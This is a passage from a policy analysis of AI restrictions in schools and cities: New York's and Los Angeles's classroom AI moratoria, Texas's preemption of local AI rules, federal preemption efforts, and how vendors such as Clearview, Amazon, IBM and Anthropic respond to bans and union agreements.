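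The lack of a penalty is less worrying where the department can switch off a feature centrally, because the ban then doesn't depend on teachers obeying it. A penalty matters more where people still have a choice, such as a teacher who opens a free chatbot on the classroom screen or a student who pastes in an answer. Gould (2026), in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*, reported that schools were responsible for carrying out the ban and disciplining students who broke it. With 1,600 schools and no common penalty, the same offence will probably lead to a quiet word in one school and a call home in another. Given what happened to suspensions in the first year of the Florida phone ban, starting without a citywide punishment may not be a bad thing.

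A more serious gap is that nobody outside the department knows how much AI the schools used before the moratorium. Officials admitted to Chalkbeat that they had little hard data. The department surveyed schools about their AI use but declined to release the results, despite repeated requests. When a reporter asked whether the city now had a list of the AI products in its schools, Mamdani said it had catalogued those it would discontinue and the five it would allow. That list covers only the products the city has ruled on, so it may omit much of what teachers were using.

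Without a baseline, the city can't show that use fell. If an audit next spring finds generative AI in 100 classrooms, that could mean the rule failed in those 100 or that it ended use in 5,000 others. Releasing the survey would take little effort, and even a flawed survey would give the review a basis for comparison.

### Personal phones and homework

The moratorium covers the roughly 1,200 hours a year that a New York student spends in school, about a fifth of their waking time. In 2023, a student who found ChatGPT blocked on a school laptop could often use a phone instead. The state's phone law closes this workaround, the most obvious one, during school hours, at least in schools that enforce the law.

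The controls also apply outside school on some devices. Gemini and AI Mode are off on the Chromebooks that the city issues to students, so a child who does homework on one at home is still partly protected, while a child using a personal laptop has no protection. Los Angeles raised the same problem of unequal access as an objection to its own block in 2023.

Neither district has a real solution for AI use in homework. A reporter told Samuels that students were using AI to cheat and asked what the city could give teachers to spot it. The chancellor replied that schools had been dealing with the problem for years, that the city would keep supporting teachers, and that conversations with parents would matter. Chalkbeat found the new guidance no more specific on this than the March version, which critics had faulted for avoiding the question.

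Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer in Los Angeles, said the district did not yet have a policy on what students may do with devices it doesn't own. Douglas Le, its interim chief information officer, said the district can track AI use on a personal device when the student is logged in to a school account. But tracking doesn't stop the student from using AI, and a student can avoid being tracked by logging out.

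For a middle school student who can use AI on a phone at home, the moratorium mostly changes what happens in lessons. That could help a great deal if lessons are where students learn to write and calculate unaided. It also gives teachers a reason to move more writing into class, where they can see it, though the screen limits mean more of it will be on paper.

### What students saw in October

About a month into the New York school year, students told a reporter that AI kept turning up in their classrooms. Teachers and administrators were using it to make slideshows, quizzes, posters and schoolwide emails (Gould, 2026, *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms*). Juno Hayes, a 17-year-old senior, returned from the summer to find a large AI-generated poster of the school mascot. "We want to make sure AI is nowhere near our education," Hayes said.

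None of this seems to have broken the rule. Teachers may use AI for planning, and a quiz that a chatbot wrote is not student-facing software, even though students take it. New York's moratorium covers the tool but not what the tool produces. Some city bans on police face recognition had the same limit, so police could still receive another agency's face search, but Berkeley's ban covers the results too.

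The case for New York's choice is practical. A ban on AI-generated materials would require principals to check where every worksheet came from, and teachers would lose a use of AI that saves them time without doing students' thinking for them. The students' complaint is partly about fairness, since some think a rule for students should also apply to teachers. The complaint is stronger for quizzes than for posters, because an AI-written quiz with a wrong answer can teach students the mistake.

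The students' accounts are also weak evidence about compliance in general. Hayes belongs to the AIM Coalition, a group of parents, educators and students critical of AI in schools, and people who dislike AI are the most likely to notice it. The accounts show that staff were using the permission they had. They are much weaker evidence about whether students were still using chatbots, and neither city seems to have published figures on that.

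The pilots had not started by early October, and the coalition that will assess them is due to publish its recommendations in April 2027. A pilot that began in November would have about five months to show results. The mayor spoke of reviewing everything when the school year ends, but the district will find it hard to wait that long if it wants new rules ready for September 2027. In late October, the district's policy page still had essentially the same terms announced that September.

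### Arguments for and against

Mamdani justified the moratorium by saying he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research paid for by companies that sell it. This argument puts the burden of proof on the sellers, which is reasonable when schools are buying tools for young children. It does not show that the tools were harmful, and a good independent study that found a benefit would weaken the mayor's case.

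State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former maths teacher, compared AI with phones. He said New York had waited through more than a decade of research before restricting smartphones in schools, and he was glad it would not wait as long with AI. Waiting does have drawbacks, but the phone studies also give reason for caution, since removing phones changed behaviour in class far more than it changed test scores. Removing a harmful technology from schools can do little measurable good, particularly if students go back to it after school.

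The AIM Coalition called the limits a good step that did not go far enough. The advocates who had asked for two years took a similar view and were especially worried about the pilots, which will give tens of thousands of high school students access to generative tools. Mamdani said he chose one year because it gave the city time to evaluate, and that he would extend the policy if the results justified it. The shorter term makes the rule easier to defend now but also easier to abandon later, so advocates who remember 2023 have reason to prefer two years.

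Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, called the policy well intentioned but the wrong decision. He objected to a "blanket one-year AI ban, without exceptions, on all uses through middle school", but the policy the city adopted does have exceptions. One use he wanted to protect was educators generating lessons for parents to use with their children at home, which looks like the kind of planning that teachers may still do. His other example was faster feedback on classroom work. The ban on AI grading may well prevent some of that, but it dates from March.

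His argument about disruption is stronger. A school that taught reading with Amira had a week's notice to change its lessons or teach them with a reduced product. Supporters of the moratorium have little answer to this except that the schools should not have been using the tutor.

Other critics say that the city is depriving students of skills they will need at work, and that school, with adults on hand, is the best place to learn them. This argument is unconvincing for a seven-year-old, because the tools will have changed several times before the child looks for a job, but it is a serious one for a 17-year-old. New York partly addressed it with compulsory lessons and career courses. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the access for high schoolers and asked the city to expand it. The argument applies more strongly to Los Angeles, which has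 taken supervised access away from older students who had it last year. Experts and students there were divided over the restrictions in October, according to EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026).

In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, said she preferred decisions by schools or communities to one mandate for a district as varied as New York. But she hoped the moratoria would lead to safer products, because AI's effect on students was largely untested. Clancy expects the moratoria to have that effect, and she called the claim that AI is now too widespread to exclude "a lazy argument".

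Size does seem to help a district put pressure on companies. A single school could not have made Google explain itself within a day, and a district can manage a filter or a contract more easily than a principal can. But Jones's preference also has merit, because a school that chose its own rule would know what it had been using before and would have teachers who agreed to stop, whereas New York's principals are carrying out somebody else's decision.

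### Beyond the two districts

The two largest districts in the country restricted AI in the same week, and some education technology experts told K-12 Dive that they were concerned about the effect elsewhere. Robert Carroll, who chairs the New York State Assembly's committee on libraries and education technology, has introduced a bill similar to New York City's policy. A state law would protect the moratorium from a change of mayor, as the phone law now protects the phone ban, but it would also make the rule harder to correct if the city's first version turned out badly.

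The federal government has not blocked the moratoria so far. In August the US Department of Education urged schools not to confuse educational technology with consumer technology, but it said limits on devices were ultimately a local decision.

In April 2026 the child safety nonprofit Fairplay brought together about 250 organisations and experts to argue for pausing AI in schools. Its model policy does not cover AI use that a school has not approved. That makes the policy much easier to follow, because a district only has to control what it buys and assigns, but a district could comply fully while its students wrote every essay with a chatbot at home. New York's rule works in nearly the same way in the lower grades, although the city announced it as a policy on students' use of AI, and parents may reasonably have understood it that way.

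## Texas and Washington: when a higher government overrides a local AI rule

If a Texas school district had copied New York's moratorium in September 2026, one of the district's software vendors could have argued that a sentence in House Bill 149 made the moratorium void. The bill, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on 1 January 2026.

Most of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* limits what people may do with AI. For example, it forbids anyone to deploy a system that intentionally encourages suicide, or to deploy one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under a much shorter section on local governments, the chapter "supersedes and preempts any ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" that a political subdivision has adopted "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems".

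A Texas city can therefore no longer fine shops for using AI. It is less clear whether a city can still forbid its own police to use facial recognition, or whether a school district can still keep chatbots out of lessons, because the section does not specify whose use of AI it covers.

### Two readings of one sentence

Read literally, the section voids internal rules too. Councils and school boards use resolutions and rules to instruct their own staff, and the section lists both alongside ordinances. The act also defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. That definition covers facial recognition as well as ChatGPT.

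Law firms have summarised the section in similarly broad terms. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) describes broad preemption of local ordinances, and Norton Rose Fulbright wrote that the act preempts any local AI regulations. Both were writing mainly for companies, which worry about the rules that bind them.

The narrower reading relies on the words "or other regulation", which suggest that the section is aimed at regulation. On this view, a city that instructs its own staff, such as police officers, is managing them, not regulating them as it would a shopkeeper. The instruction is therefore not a regulation, even if the council puts it in a resolution.

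A second law is the best evidence for the narrow reading. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* requires local governments to adopt a state code of ethics for AI, along with minimum standards for systems that largely decide whether somebody gets a government service. The standards must include guidelines for acceptable use policies. This bill and House Bill 149 both passed their final votes on 30 May 2025. If House Bill 149 voids every local rule about using AI, then legislators voted on the same day to require such rules and to void them.

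A company could argue that rules the state orders are safe and only a city's own additions are void. That reading would also void ordinary school discipline rules. *AI Guidelines and Legal Overview* (O'Connor, 2026), a set of training slides for Texas school officials, quotes a policy that districts adopted in 2025-26, which treats completing an assignment with AI as academic dishonesty unless the teacher approved it. On the literal reading, a district could not enforce its own rule against handing in a chatbot's essay, a result very few legislators can have wanted.

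Texas courts also expect the legislature to be unmistakably clear when it takes a power away from a home-rule city. That helps Austin more than it helps a school district, whose powers come more directly from state statutes.

McKamie (2026), a Texas municipal lawyer, comes closest to a direct answer in *LLMs in Municipal Practice*. He writes that cities may still govern their own AI use by administrative policy, while the act preempts ordinances aimed at private use. He also urges city law offices to ban staff from putting confidential records into public chatbots, so he evidently thinks such bans are lawful. The House committee's *Bill Analysis* repeats the section almost word for word. No court or attorney general seems to have published a ruling on the question.

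The two readings give these results:

| Rule | Literal reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A city fines shops for using facial recognition | Void | Void |
| A city bars companies from using it on city property | Void | Arguable, since the city is the landlord |
| A city forbids its own police to use it | Void | Valid |
| A school board pauses chatbots in lessons | Void | Valid |
| A district lets its contract for an AI tutor expire | Valid | Valid |
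| A private employer pauses AI for its staff | Valid | Valid |

The narrow reading is probably right, but an institution does not have to rely on it entirely. Letting one contract expire is a purchasing decision rather than a rule, so it stands under either reading.

The act excludes hospital districts from its definition of "governmental entity", so its ban on social scoring by governments does not apply to them. But the preemption section uses the term "political subdivision", which probably does include them. A public hospital district that paused AI note-taking could therefore face a preemption argument that a private hospital would not.

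### Austin as the test case

Austin's 2020 ban on facial recognition is more vulnerable to the Texas act than most internal rules are. The ban is a resolution, a type of measure the act lists, and it applies to private companies on city property as well as the police. The part covering companies looks weaker, even though the city could argue that it is acting as a landlord.

If the whole resolution fell, state law would not replace it. House Bill 149 limits how governments identify people with biometric data or with images gathered from the internet without consent, but only where the gathering would infringe a legal right. Its definition of biometric data also excludes photographs and data generated from them, and a typical face search begins with a photograph. O'Connor's slides describe the act as prohibiting AI systems designed to identify people by biometrics, which makes it sound much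 stricter than it is.

If Austin lost its resolution, the council could no longer bind the police chief on face searches. That would matter because detectives were already getting results from a neighbouring department despite the resolution. The chief could still forbid searches by departmental order, since the act requires no city to use AI. The act also sets no penalty for keeping a preempted rule on the books.

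Austin has acted as though it still has power over its own departments. On 23 December 2025, nine days before the act took effect, the city instructed its manager by memorandum to write internal AI standards covering human oversight, jobs, and the effects on energy and water, The Austin Chronicle reported. The city must also consult the union that represents its employees before AI tools change their duties.

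The council then went beyond a memorandum and passed its surveillance ordinance, the TRUST Act, 10–0 with one member absent, according to Y'ALL, City Hall (2026), an unofficial tracker of council business. The February resolution behind it, the City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), directed staff to write an ordinance ruling out facial recognition and AI tools "inconsistent with City policy".

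Austin's lawyers probably did not think an ordinance about the city's own technology would be void, or they would have advised against passing it, but this is only weak evidence of what a court would decide. The new ordinance also depends on a policy set elsewhere, because it uses the phrase "inconsistent with City policy." If House Bill 149 voided the 2020 resolution, that phrase would cover facial recognition only if the city had another policy against it.

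The question may stay open for years, because few people have a reason to bring it to court. A shop fined by a city would raise preemption in its defence, but a detective whom the council forbids to run a search has no fine to contest. The act also gives the attorney general exclusive power to enforce the chapter, apart from some sanctions by state agencies, and gives private parties no right to sue.

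Texas has a record of using other laws against its cities. A 2026 attorney general's opinion found an Austin energy code unenforceable because it discriminated against natural gas, according to Lloyd Gosselink's *Municipal Corner*, a law firm's newsletter. *City of Dallas Lawsuit* (2025), a court filing, relies on a 2023 statute that voids local rules in fields that several state codes already cover. When a legislator asked Dallas in 2023 which of its ordinances that law would affect, the city listed 133. These disputes don't settle whether a city may restrict itself, but they suggest that Texas officials and litigants will read a preemption law as broadly as its wording allows.

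### "Right to compute" and other bills

Other legislatures are considering limits on local AI rules. The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) counted 12 such bills in nine states as of late April 2026. Two were advancing, in Arizona and New Hampshire, and four had failed, two in Florida and two in New Hampshire. The other six had not failed but were not advancing.

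The Center campaigns against what it calls abusive preemption, so it may count generously. It may also have missed some AI bills, because it had never tracked them before. Its *2026 Mid-Session Trends in State Preemption* (2026) reports that it was following nearly 850 preemption bills of all kinds in 2026, so the AI bills made up between 1% and 2% of the total.

It sorted ten of the 12 into three groups:

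| Type | Bills | Would it reach an institution's rules for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to compute | New Hampshire (two), Ohio, South Carolina, Virginia | Possibly, because most of them count a "policy" or "condition" as government action |
| Foreign-run AI | Florida (two), Georgia | Yes, by forbidding local governments to use certain products |
| Local regulation of AI | Illinois, New Hampshire | Unclear, as in Texas |

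A right-to-compute law protects people's freedom to own and use computing tools, including AI. Montana enacted one in 2025. Most of the five bills follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that supplies state legislators with draft laws. ALEC wants any government restriction on lawful computing to be "narrowly tailored and demonstrably necessary to fulfill a compelling government interest", as quoted in Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026).

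Those words come from constitutional law, where they describe the hardest test a government rule can face. A city would have to show that its restriction served a vital purpose and that no milder rule would achieve it.

New York's moratorium would be hard to defend under such a test. Mamdani based his case for it on the lack of independent evidence that AI helps younger students, but a right-to-compute law puts the burden of proof on the government. Such a law therefore makes pauses adopted for lack of evidence the hardest to defend.

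The test may not apply to schools. The case for a right to use a computer is strongest when you own the computer, and a student has no obvious right to run a chatbot on a district laptop. A student's own phone is less clear-cut, because ALEC names hardware and a rule against using the phone at lunch is a government restriction. A court would probably give schools more leeway, but a legislature that wants to keep its phone law should write an explicit exception for it.

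Leslie Zellers, a lawyer at the Local Solutions Support Center, told Route Fifty that no right is absolute, and gave bans on indoor smoking as an example. She is right, but ALEC's test does allow restrictions that a government can justify, so the dispute is over how much proof a city needs. A demanding test seems reasonable when a city council wants to stop adults running lawful software at home, but it is excessive when a principal is deciding what goes on the school's laptops.

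The foreign-AI bills would instead take a choice away from local governments by banning products, so a district could not use a Chinese or European system even if it wanted to. According to O'Connor's slides, Texas districts already may not buy or use DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen.

### Washington's attempts

Congress first considered a draft federal budget bill in 2025 that would have barred states and their political subdivisions from enforcing AI laws or regulations for ten years. Those that enforced them anyway could have lost substantial federal funds. Texas Governor Greg Abbott described the proposal in his signing message for House Bill 149, and wrote that he was signing the bill because it was unclear what federal law would ultimately require.

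That moratorium would certainly have stopped a city from regulating shops. It might also have covered a school board's written policy, if a court counted the policy as a regulation and suspending a student as enforcing it. It would almost certainly not have covered a decision not to buy AI. According to Ropes & Gray (2025), the draft made an exception for measures meant to speed up AI deployment, so the moratorium might have blocked a local rule that kept chatbots out of schools but would not have blocked one that helped schools adopt them.

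The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. A second attempt later that year also failed.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, according to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but this one directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and threatens to withhold funds from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The White House has also put direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

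The order is less of a threat to schools and agencies than it sounds, because it asks officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety and on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. A school's pause on chatbots fits well with both exceptions. The threat to funding is more serious, since a state that fears losing federal money might pressure its own cities over their AI rules.

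So far the pressure has not stopped the states, which had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, slightly behind the previous year's pace, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to make AI developers hire independent auditors, and the sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, described the state as "pretty independent" (Fortune, 2026). But states often deny their cities the local control they defend against Washington. Another Illinois bill that year proposed taking away the power of home-rule cities to regulate how companies process personal data.

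In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Illinois's audit requirement looks like a development law, because it concerns how a company builds and checks its models. New York's moratorium concerns who uses the finished product, so the draft should not override it.

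The boundary is harder to draw when the government is the buyer. Suppose a city will buy chatbots only from developers that have passed an independent audit. The condition affects how companies develop AI, but the city is spending its own money, and a company that dislikes the condition can sell elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit's airport decision suggests that the condition would be legally safer as a contract term than as an ordinance with fines.

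A Senate draft followed in September. In that draft or any later one, a school or agency should check whether the override covers the use of AI as well as its development, whether it names political subdivisions, and whether it exempts governments' own purchasing. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse when the Congress elected in November takes office in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

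### Is it safer to restrict yourself?

A local government's limits on its own AI use are arguably safer from being overridden, because declining a product takes no lawmaking power that a higher government could withdraw. These limits also leave fewer opponents with grounds to sue, because a company that loses a sale has usually lost nothing it was entitled to.

This argument is strong against the federal government. A presumption protects a government's purchasing, and the Supreme Court has also held that Congress may not order states to carry out federal programmes. Congress could offer money to schools that use AI, or attach conditions to money it already gives them, but it would have great trouble ordering a district to hand out chatbots.

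The argument is much weaker against a state. As New York's phone law shows, a state can overrule its own schools, and it can tell them what to buy as well as what to ban. In 2025, Leo Wilson's *H.B. No. 2400* took the opposite approach to House Bill 149 and proposed forbidding every school district and open-enrolment charter school in Texas to use AI for instruction. A legislature that can consider pausing AI in all its schools can also forbid any of them to pause it.

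No state law cited here forbids a district to pause AI outright, but Texas's mandates encourage districts to manage the technology. Under Senate Bill 1964 and its implementing rules, a district has to adopt the code of ethics, train staff and appoint an AI risk officer, who keeps an inventory of certain systems and, in O'Connor's account, holds "Kill-switch trigger authority". A district that pauses AI still has to do some of this, but the inventory would give it a better baseline than New York had, and the risk officer would be the natural person to run the pause.

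These duties could still make a pause less likely. Once a district has trained its staff, chosen its products and written its contracts, stopping wastes that work. Many Texas boards have also adopted a policy that employees and students "shall be permitted to explore AI", which a board would have to amend before announcing a pause. Otherwise a parent might successfully complain that the pause violates the district's own policy.

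A private hospital or law firm is in the strongest position to keep an AI pause because it is not a political subdivision. A state agency is in the weakest, because the governor or the legislature can usually reverse its policy without any preemption law. A city or school district falls between them, and its risk of being overridden depends on the state. If it is worried about preemption, it can rely mainly on purchasing decisions and filter settings and pass as few resolutions that resemble regulations as possible. The drawback is that an administrator can reverse a filter setting as quietly as Los Angeles adopted one.

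### The case for uniform rules

Companies have a real complaint about local AI laws. If each of 50 states required a different safety test, a developer would have to pass all 50 or withdraw from some markets, which would be harder for a small company than for Google. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described the states as going in "fifty different directions", according to the Institute for Family Studies, which disputes the administration's account. Texas Policy Research's *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption* adds that without a national framework, one large state could set the standard for everyone.

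The case for uniformity is strong for rules about how companies build models. A model is the same in Dallas as in Denver, and a city council is poorly placed to judge whether it could help somebody build a weapon. A single national rule could also hold developers to one clear duty, if Congress writes one. The 2025 moratorium would have removed local rules without replacing them, which is different from making them uniform.

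The case for overriding a local rule is much weaker when an institution restricts only its own use of AI. A school that declines to use a chatbot doesn't require its maker to pass a new test or redesign the product. There also isn't much of a patchwork of local rules yet. By mid-2025, only about 21 of roughly 22,000 American cities and counties had published AI policies, according to McKamie, and many of those policies presumably concern the government's own staff.

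Purchasing rules can also vary from district to district, however. If 1,000 districts each sent a company a different 40-page questionnaire about its AI, the company would have 40,000 pages to answer, and small companies might give up. Texas's state code of ethics, which every district must adopt, could reduce that work without requiring any district to buy anything. A state could go further and publish one list of products whose AI features a district can switch off. That would help sellers, and it would have saved New York's officials from working through 38 contracts themselves.

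## Sellers: how companies resist, adapt to and profit from bans

In August 2019, a police officer in Alameda, California, told the facial recognition company Clearview AI that the department faced "an uphill battle" to get a paid contract approved. Clearview co-founder Richard Schwartz replied by email, asking whether officials would let "politics and deliberately misleading reports" keep a life-saving tool from the police. The city banned facial recognition that December. BuzzFeed News, which obtained the email through a records request, reported that officers kept using Clearview until at least February 2020 without city officials knowing.

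The officers did not need a contract because Clearview gave free trials to almost anyone with a police or government email address. Most trials allowed unlimited searches for 30 days. The company told police in Lakeland, Florida, "It only takes one minute to install," and it encouraged officers to "run wild". The company hoped that officers who liked the tool would persuade their departments to pay for it, which is also how office software such as Slack and Dropbox spreads.

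By February 2020 more than 7,000 people at 1,803 public agencies had run almost 340,000 searches with Clearview's software. The figures come from an anonymous source, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed them. When reporters contacted the agencies, 337 confirmed that staff had tried the software, 210 denied it and most did not answer. The denials are weak evidence, because another 69 agencies first denied using it and then discovered that they had. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, told the reporters, "Our officers can't sign up for something like that on their own," but a search of his department's records later showed that some had.

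The trials did not always lead to sales. Police in Leawood, Kansas, ran 50 searches and decided not to buy. But a trial could bypass a council's control over purchases even if the department never spent any money. Clearview began requiring a superior's approval after March 2020, and Utah's legislature passed a bill that forbids state agencies from accepting free trials of this kind. A school district could easily apply Utah's approach to AI tools by requiring staff to get the same approval for a free account as for a paid one.

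### Free accounts for teachers

AI companies also give accounts directly to teachers, though with many more safeguards than Clearview had. In July 2026 Anthropic launched a free version of its chatbot Claude for American schoolteachers. ChatGPT for Teachers and a Microsoft programme were already available, and EdSurge's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Teachers* (2026) described the market as increasingly competitive. Anthropic's product is for adults only, and the company promised not to train its models on teachers' conversations.

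Teachers are signing up for AI tools without their districts, which creates a legal problem. Leonie Haimson, a New York education advocate who campaigns for an AI moratorium, told Straight Arrow in *Big tech pitches AI for teacher burnout. Educators call it a Band-Aid* that federal privacy law requires the district to control student data, usually through a contract. The National Education Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Colorado, published a commentary criticising Anthropic for encouraging teachers to upload class rosters and attendance records. In August Anthropic clarified that teachers who upload student work without their district's approval might break the law, according to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026).

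Anthropic now offers districts a free version too. Its *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* describes a process called "domain capture", which moves teachers who had already signed up with a school email address into an account that the district manages. This largely answers Haimson's objection, because the district then holds the privacy agreement. But some staff may depend on the product before officials have considered whether to adopt it. Clearview also wanted staff use to come before official adoption, but Anthropic's process ends with the district in control of the accounts.

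A pause on student-facing AI would not affect teacher accounts, so companies could keep building a customer base among teachers during the pause.

### AI that arrives after the sale

When a seller adds AI to software that an institution already uses, the institution has to find the feature and refuse it. Mayor Mamdani said that AI had "found its way" into New York's classroom products, according to the NYC Mayor's Office, and the city disabled the feature or dropped the product in 38 cases. Gemini came pre-loaded on many students' laptops, Chalkbeat reported. Klein notes that other ordinary tools, such as the design program Canva and Microsoft's PowerPoint, also have generative features.

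The default favours the seller because a busy administrator who does nothing leaves the AI on. Google's plan for 2027 reverses the default, but a school would have to give up the search engine to refuse the AI in Search.

Police departments may soon face a similar problem. Kimery (2026) reported in *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* that the company Vidizmo was offering to run face recognition on data exported from Flock's licence plate cameras. A council that approved plate readers may never have debated face recognition. San Francisco's ban would cover such an addition because it applies to using the technology as well as buying it, but a rule about buying cameras might not. The report describes a sales pitch and does not show that any department has bought the service.

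### The training academy

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with nearly 1.9 million members, announced a training academy with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The five-year partnership is worth $23 million, according to Sparks. K-12 Dive reported that the academy aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030. That works out to less than $60 a teacher.

Amelia Vance, who runs a student privacy nonprofit, told Education Week that the money meant more than the general pledges of support companies were signing, because it had a clear dollar amount. Companies also benefit, since teachers who learn on their products are more likely to ask for them. The AFT and another union that took company money set conditions to limit this. According to The Independent, educators design and lead the courses, which cover several companies' tools, and the unions own the materials.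 These conditions should keep a course from becoming an advertisement for one chatbot, but a course in using AI is still based on the assumption that teachers should use it.

The money does not seem to have bought the unions' support for student chatbots. In May 2026 the AFT called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, and in September the president of its New York branch, Michael Mulgrew, backed the city's moratorium.

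The academy could still have a less visible influence. Mulgrew told Sparks that teachers already trained in AI should examine the products before the city considers lifting the moratorium. Some of those teachers will presumably have trained at the academy, which the sellers help to fund. The funding is no reason to exclude them, because reviewers need to understand the tools, but the city should also include some reviewers with no connection to the academy.

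### Lobbying for a law instead of a ban

In June 2020, as Microsoft announced that it would stop selling facial recognition to police, Matt Cagle of the ACLU accused it of promoting laws in several states that would "legitimize and expand" police use. The ACLU particularly objected to a California bill that Microsoft supported, according to Fortune (2020). Microsoft presented itself as asking for regulation. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a law that sets conditions on police use also permits it.

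Virginia did this in 2022, when it replaced its ban with a law that facial recognition companies had lobbied on. ALEC gets involved earlier by supplying the text, and many of the preemption bills follow its draft "right to compute" law.

Federal lobbying reports offer limited evidence of how companies respond to local bans. They give a company's total spending for each quarter and list the issues it raised, but they do not divide the money between those issues. They also leave out lobbying of city councils and school boards. A large total for Google or Microsoft would therefore not show that either had spent anything to oppose New York's moratorium. Virginia's case is more informative because participants described what lobbyists did to a particular bill.

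### What became of the 2020 pauses

Amazon, Microsoft and IBM all limited their facial recognition business in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder. Their promises sounded similar, but differences in scope largely determined what happened next.

In 2020 IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition. Three years later it signed a contract with Britain's Home Office to build a national biometrics database, according to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The contract includes face matching for immigration control, passports and police investigations. It was first listed at £65.6 million and later corrected to £54.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear*. IBM can argue that a system built for one customer is not "general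 purpose", but on that reading its promise ruled out little that a large government would want to buy.

Amazon paused police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, for one year. In May 2021 it extended the pause "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The pause was still in the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, in May 2026. It has outlasted New Orleans's ban, Virginia's ban and New York's first block on ChatGPT.

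Amazon's moratorium is narrower than the original announcement suggested. The terms cover only the use of the face comparison feature by "police departments" in criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports, based on archived copies of the terms, that the words about criminal investigations first appeared on 26 June 2020, about two weeks after the announcement.

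By January 2024, the FBI was using Rekognition to find things such as weapons and nudity in images. Amazon said nothing in the government's disclosure showed a violation, and the FBI would not say whether it could use the face features. The AWS terms also set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that compare faces in criminal investigations. That phrase is broader than "police departments" and seems to include the FBI. Read together, this clause and the one on police departments would let a federal agency compare faces in criminal investigations, which city police may not do.

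Microsoft's pause on police sales of facial recognition was to last until the United States had a strong law on the technology that protected human rights, according to BuzzFeed News. Microsoft says it has since required new customers to apply for access to its face recognition tools and state their intended use. In 2024 it also barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

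Two of the three companies therefore kept their promises, at least as written. This probably cost them little, since police face searches must have been a small share of Amazon's or Microsoft's sales. Clearview had built its business around the police and kept selling to them. In August 2020, two months after the larger companies withdrew, US immigration enforcement signed a $224,000 contract with Clearview, and by March 2021 the company claimed 3,100 agencies as users. Nobody has shown that these customers would otherwise have chosen Amazon or Microsoft, but a department that wanted face searches could still buy them.

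The pauses are also poor evidence that buyers can change products by refusing them, because the buyers were police departments, many of which wanted the tool. The pressure came from protesters, civil rights groups and some of the companies' own critics.

### The contract that a teachers' union obtained

On 10 November 2026 the AFT and its New York branch announced that Anthropic had signed a binding agreement on AI in schools. Microsoft had signed first, in September, when Fortune (2026) reported that the AFT was still hoping for signatures from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreement's ten principles include these:

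- The company may not train AI models on data from students or teachers, apart from a narrow exception for safety.
- Schools control how long the company keeps data and when it deletes it.
- People make the important decisions, and companion chatbots are forbidden.
- Schools control major new features, and can take their data to another supplier.

*Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026), which relied on the union's announcement, reported that the terms apply automatically to districts that already have an agreement for Claude for Teachers. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) also reported that existing agreements were covered. The text of the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (National Academy for AI Instruction, 2026) is narrower. It covers customers who have "opted in" and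 gives Anthropic 90 days to make the protections available on request. A district would be wise to request them in writing.

Anthropic had already promised in July not to train on teachers' conversations, so the main gain was that the promise became contractual. This matters because a company can edit a promise on its website at any time. However, the agreement lasts only two years unless both sides renew it in writing.

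The agreement's definition of an educational product also leaves out general-purpose search, office and communication software, even when schools license it. If Google signed, the AI summaries in its search engine would probably fall outside the agreement. The protection against unwanted new features therefore does not cover some of the products that New York and Los Angeles have found hardest to control.

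The companies also help pay for the academy, which signs the agreement on behalf of educators and can expel a company for a serious breach. Districts have some protection from this conflict of interest because they can write the terms into their own contracts and enforce them directly.

The campaign group Fairplay welcomed Microsoft's deal but regretted that unions had to fill the gap, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. The deal does not settle whether chatbots help students learn, so Mulgrew could support both it and the pause without contradiction.

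### Why New York can make demands

A seller deciding whether to remove a feature for a buyer weighs the buyer's share of its sales against the cost of making and maintaining a version without AI. It also considers how soon the contract comes up for renewal and how much leaving would cost the buyer, since it has less reason to accommodate a buyer that cannot afford to leave.

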